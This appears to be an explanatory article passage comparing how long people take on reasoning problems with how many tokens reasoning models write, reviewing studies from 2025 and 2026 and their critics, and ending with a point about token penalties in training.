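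Practiced skill is the human form of stored optimization, and it has the same weakness in unfamiliar situations. Because measures of effort during a task leave out the years of practice before it, low effort is poor evidence of modest ability. A skilled driver or chess player may report almost no effort while performing better than a beginner who is straining.

People also save effort by relying on their surroundings, as AI agents do when they hand work to tools. Kool and colleagues cite findings that people look up information they could hold in memory. Someone who writes a shopping list, for example, thinks less in the shop.

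### Reasoning models and human response times

Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, so researchers can test whether problems that take people longer also take models longer. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues did this in 2025 with seven kinds of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles about working out how one coloured grid turns into another. They timed people to the millisecond. For the models, they counted tokens instead of measuring processing time, which depends more on the hardware, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

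*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that models wrote more tokens on problems that took people longer. For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between people's response times and the number of tokens averaged 0.57 within each kind of problem, which means that response times account for about a third of the variation in tokens. The correlation between kinds reached 0.97, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on seven data points.

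Three replies followed in 2026. Ivan Vankov and colleagues found that changing a model's effort setting made almost no difference to its accuracy on five of six tasks, and that models wrote at length even about 2 + 2. They suspected that token counts reflect learned wordiness. Yueqing Hu argued that the written steps may not record the real computation. Marin Dujmović pointed out that two systems can behave alike for different reasons, as a bird and a car both move. De Varda and colleagues answered that they had claimed a match in the amount of effort, not in mechanism.

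Hu and Wang then tested two open models at three effort settings on six tasks. The correlation with human times stayed almost the same at every setting, but this is limited support because the setting barely changed the number of tokens on most tasks. Their arithmetic results are better evidence. Carrying a digit slows people down in sums written as numerals but not clearly in sums written as words, and the larger model's token counts showed the same difference. A general tendency to write more would be unlikely to produce this pattern. They also cite a finding that models trained to imitate a reasoning model's text lose much of the match with human times, with the average correlation falling from 0.64 to 0.34. These models keep the style of long reasoning but no longer write more on the problems that take people longer.

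It is unsettled how widely human response times match the length of models' reasoning traces. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) finds a match when people and models look for the best explanation of some facts, even after controlling for question length, which alone correlated at 0.67 with human response times. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match on 50 items built on invented words, although one model, o4-mini, wrote more where people were slower. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) cautions that a longer trace, like a longer response time, may not reveal which process produced it.

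*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed three of de Varda's tasks, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the coloured-grid puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones. Some of those who failed had evidently given up early. The quickest quarter of failures involved a median of 16 changes to the grid, against 79 for the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones and contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually". Intuitive reasoning showed a similar pattern, though the result for people was statistically uncertain. On the third task, relational reasoning, whether the models' failed attempts were longer depended on the method of comparison, and each model had made only five to eight mistakes.

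People and models may thus find the same problems hard but stop at different points. This difference matters when training penalizes token use. If a model's longest traces are mostly failures, the penalty can cut its average token count a good deal by training it to abandon hopeless attempts sooner, without making its successful searches less thorough.
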